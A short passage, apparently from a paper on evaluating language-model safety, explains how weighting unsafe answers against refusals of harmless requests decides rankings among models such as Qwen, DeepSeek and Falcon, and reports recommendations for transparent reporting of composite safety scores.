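Qwen does better than Llama and Airavata on both measures, so no pair of positive weights could rank either model above Qwen. The evaluator needs weights only to choose among Qwen, DeepSeek and Falcon. That choice depends on how many refusals of harmless requests the evaluator would accept to prevent one unsafe answer.

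Wang and colleagues recommend reporting a safety score together with what it measures, how the evaluator calculated it and which models the evaluation covered. For a corrected composite, the report should also give the final weight on each original criterion, so readers can see whether any weight is negative.
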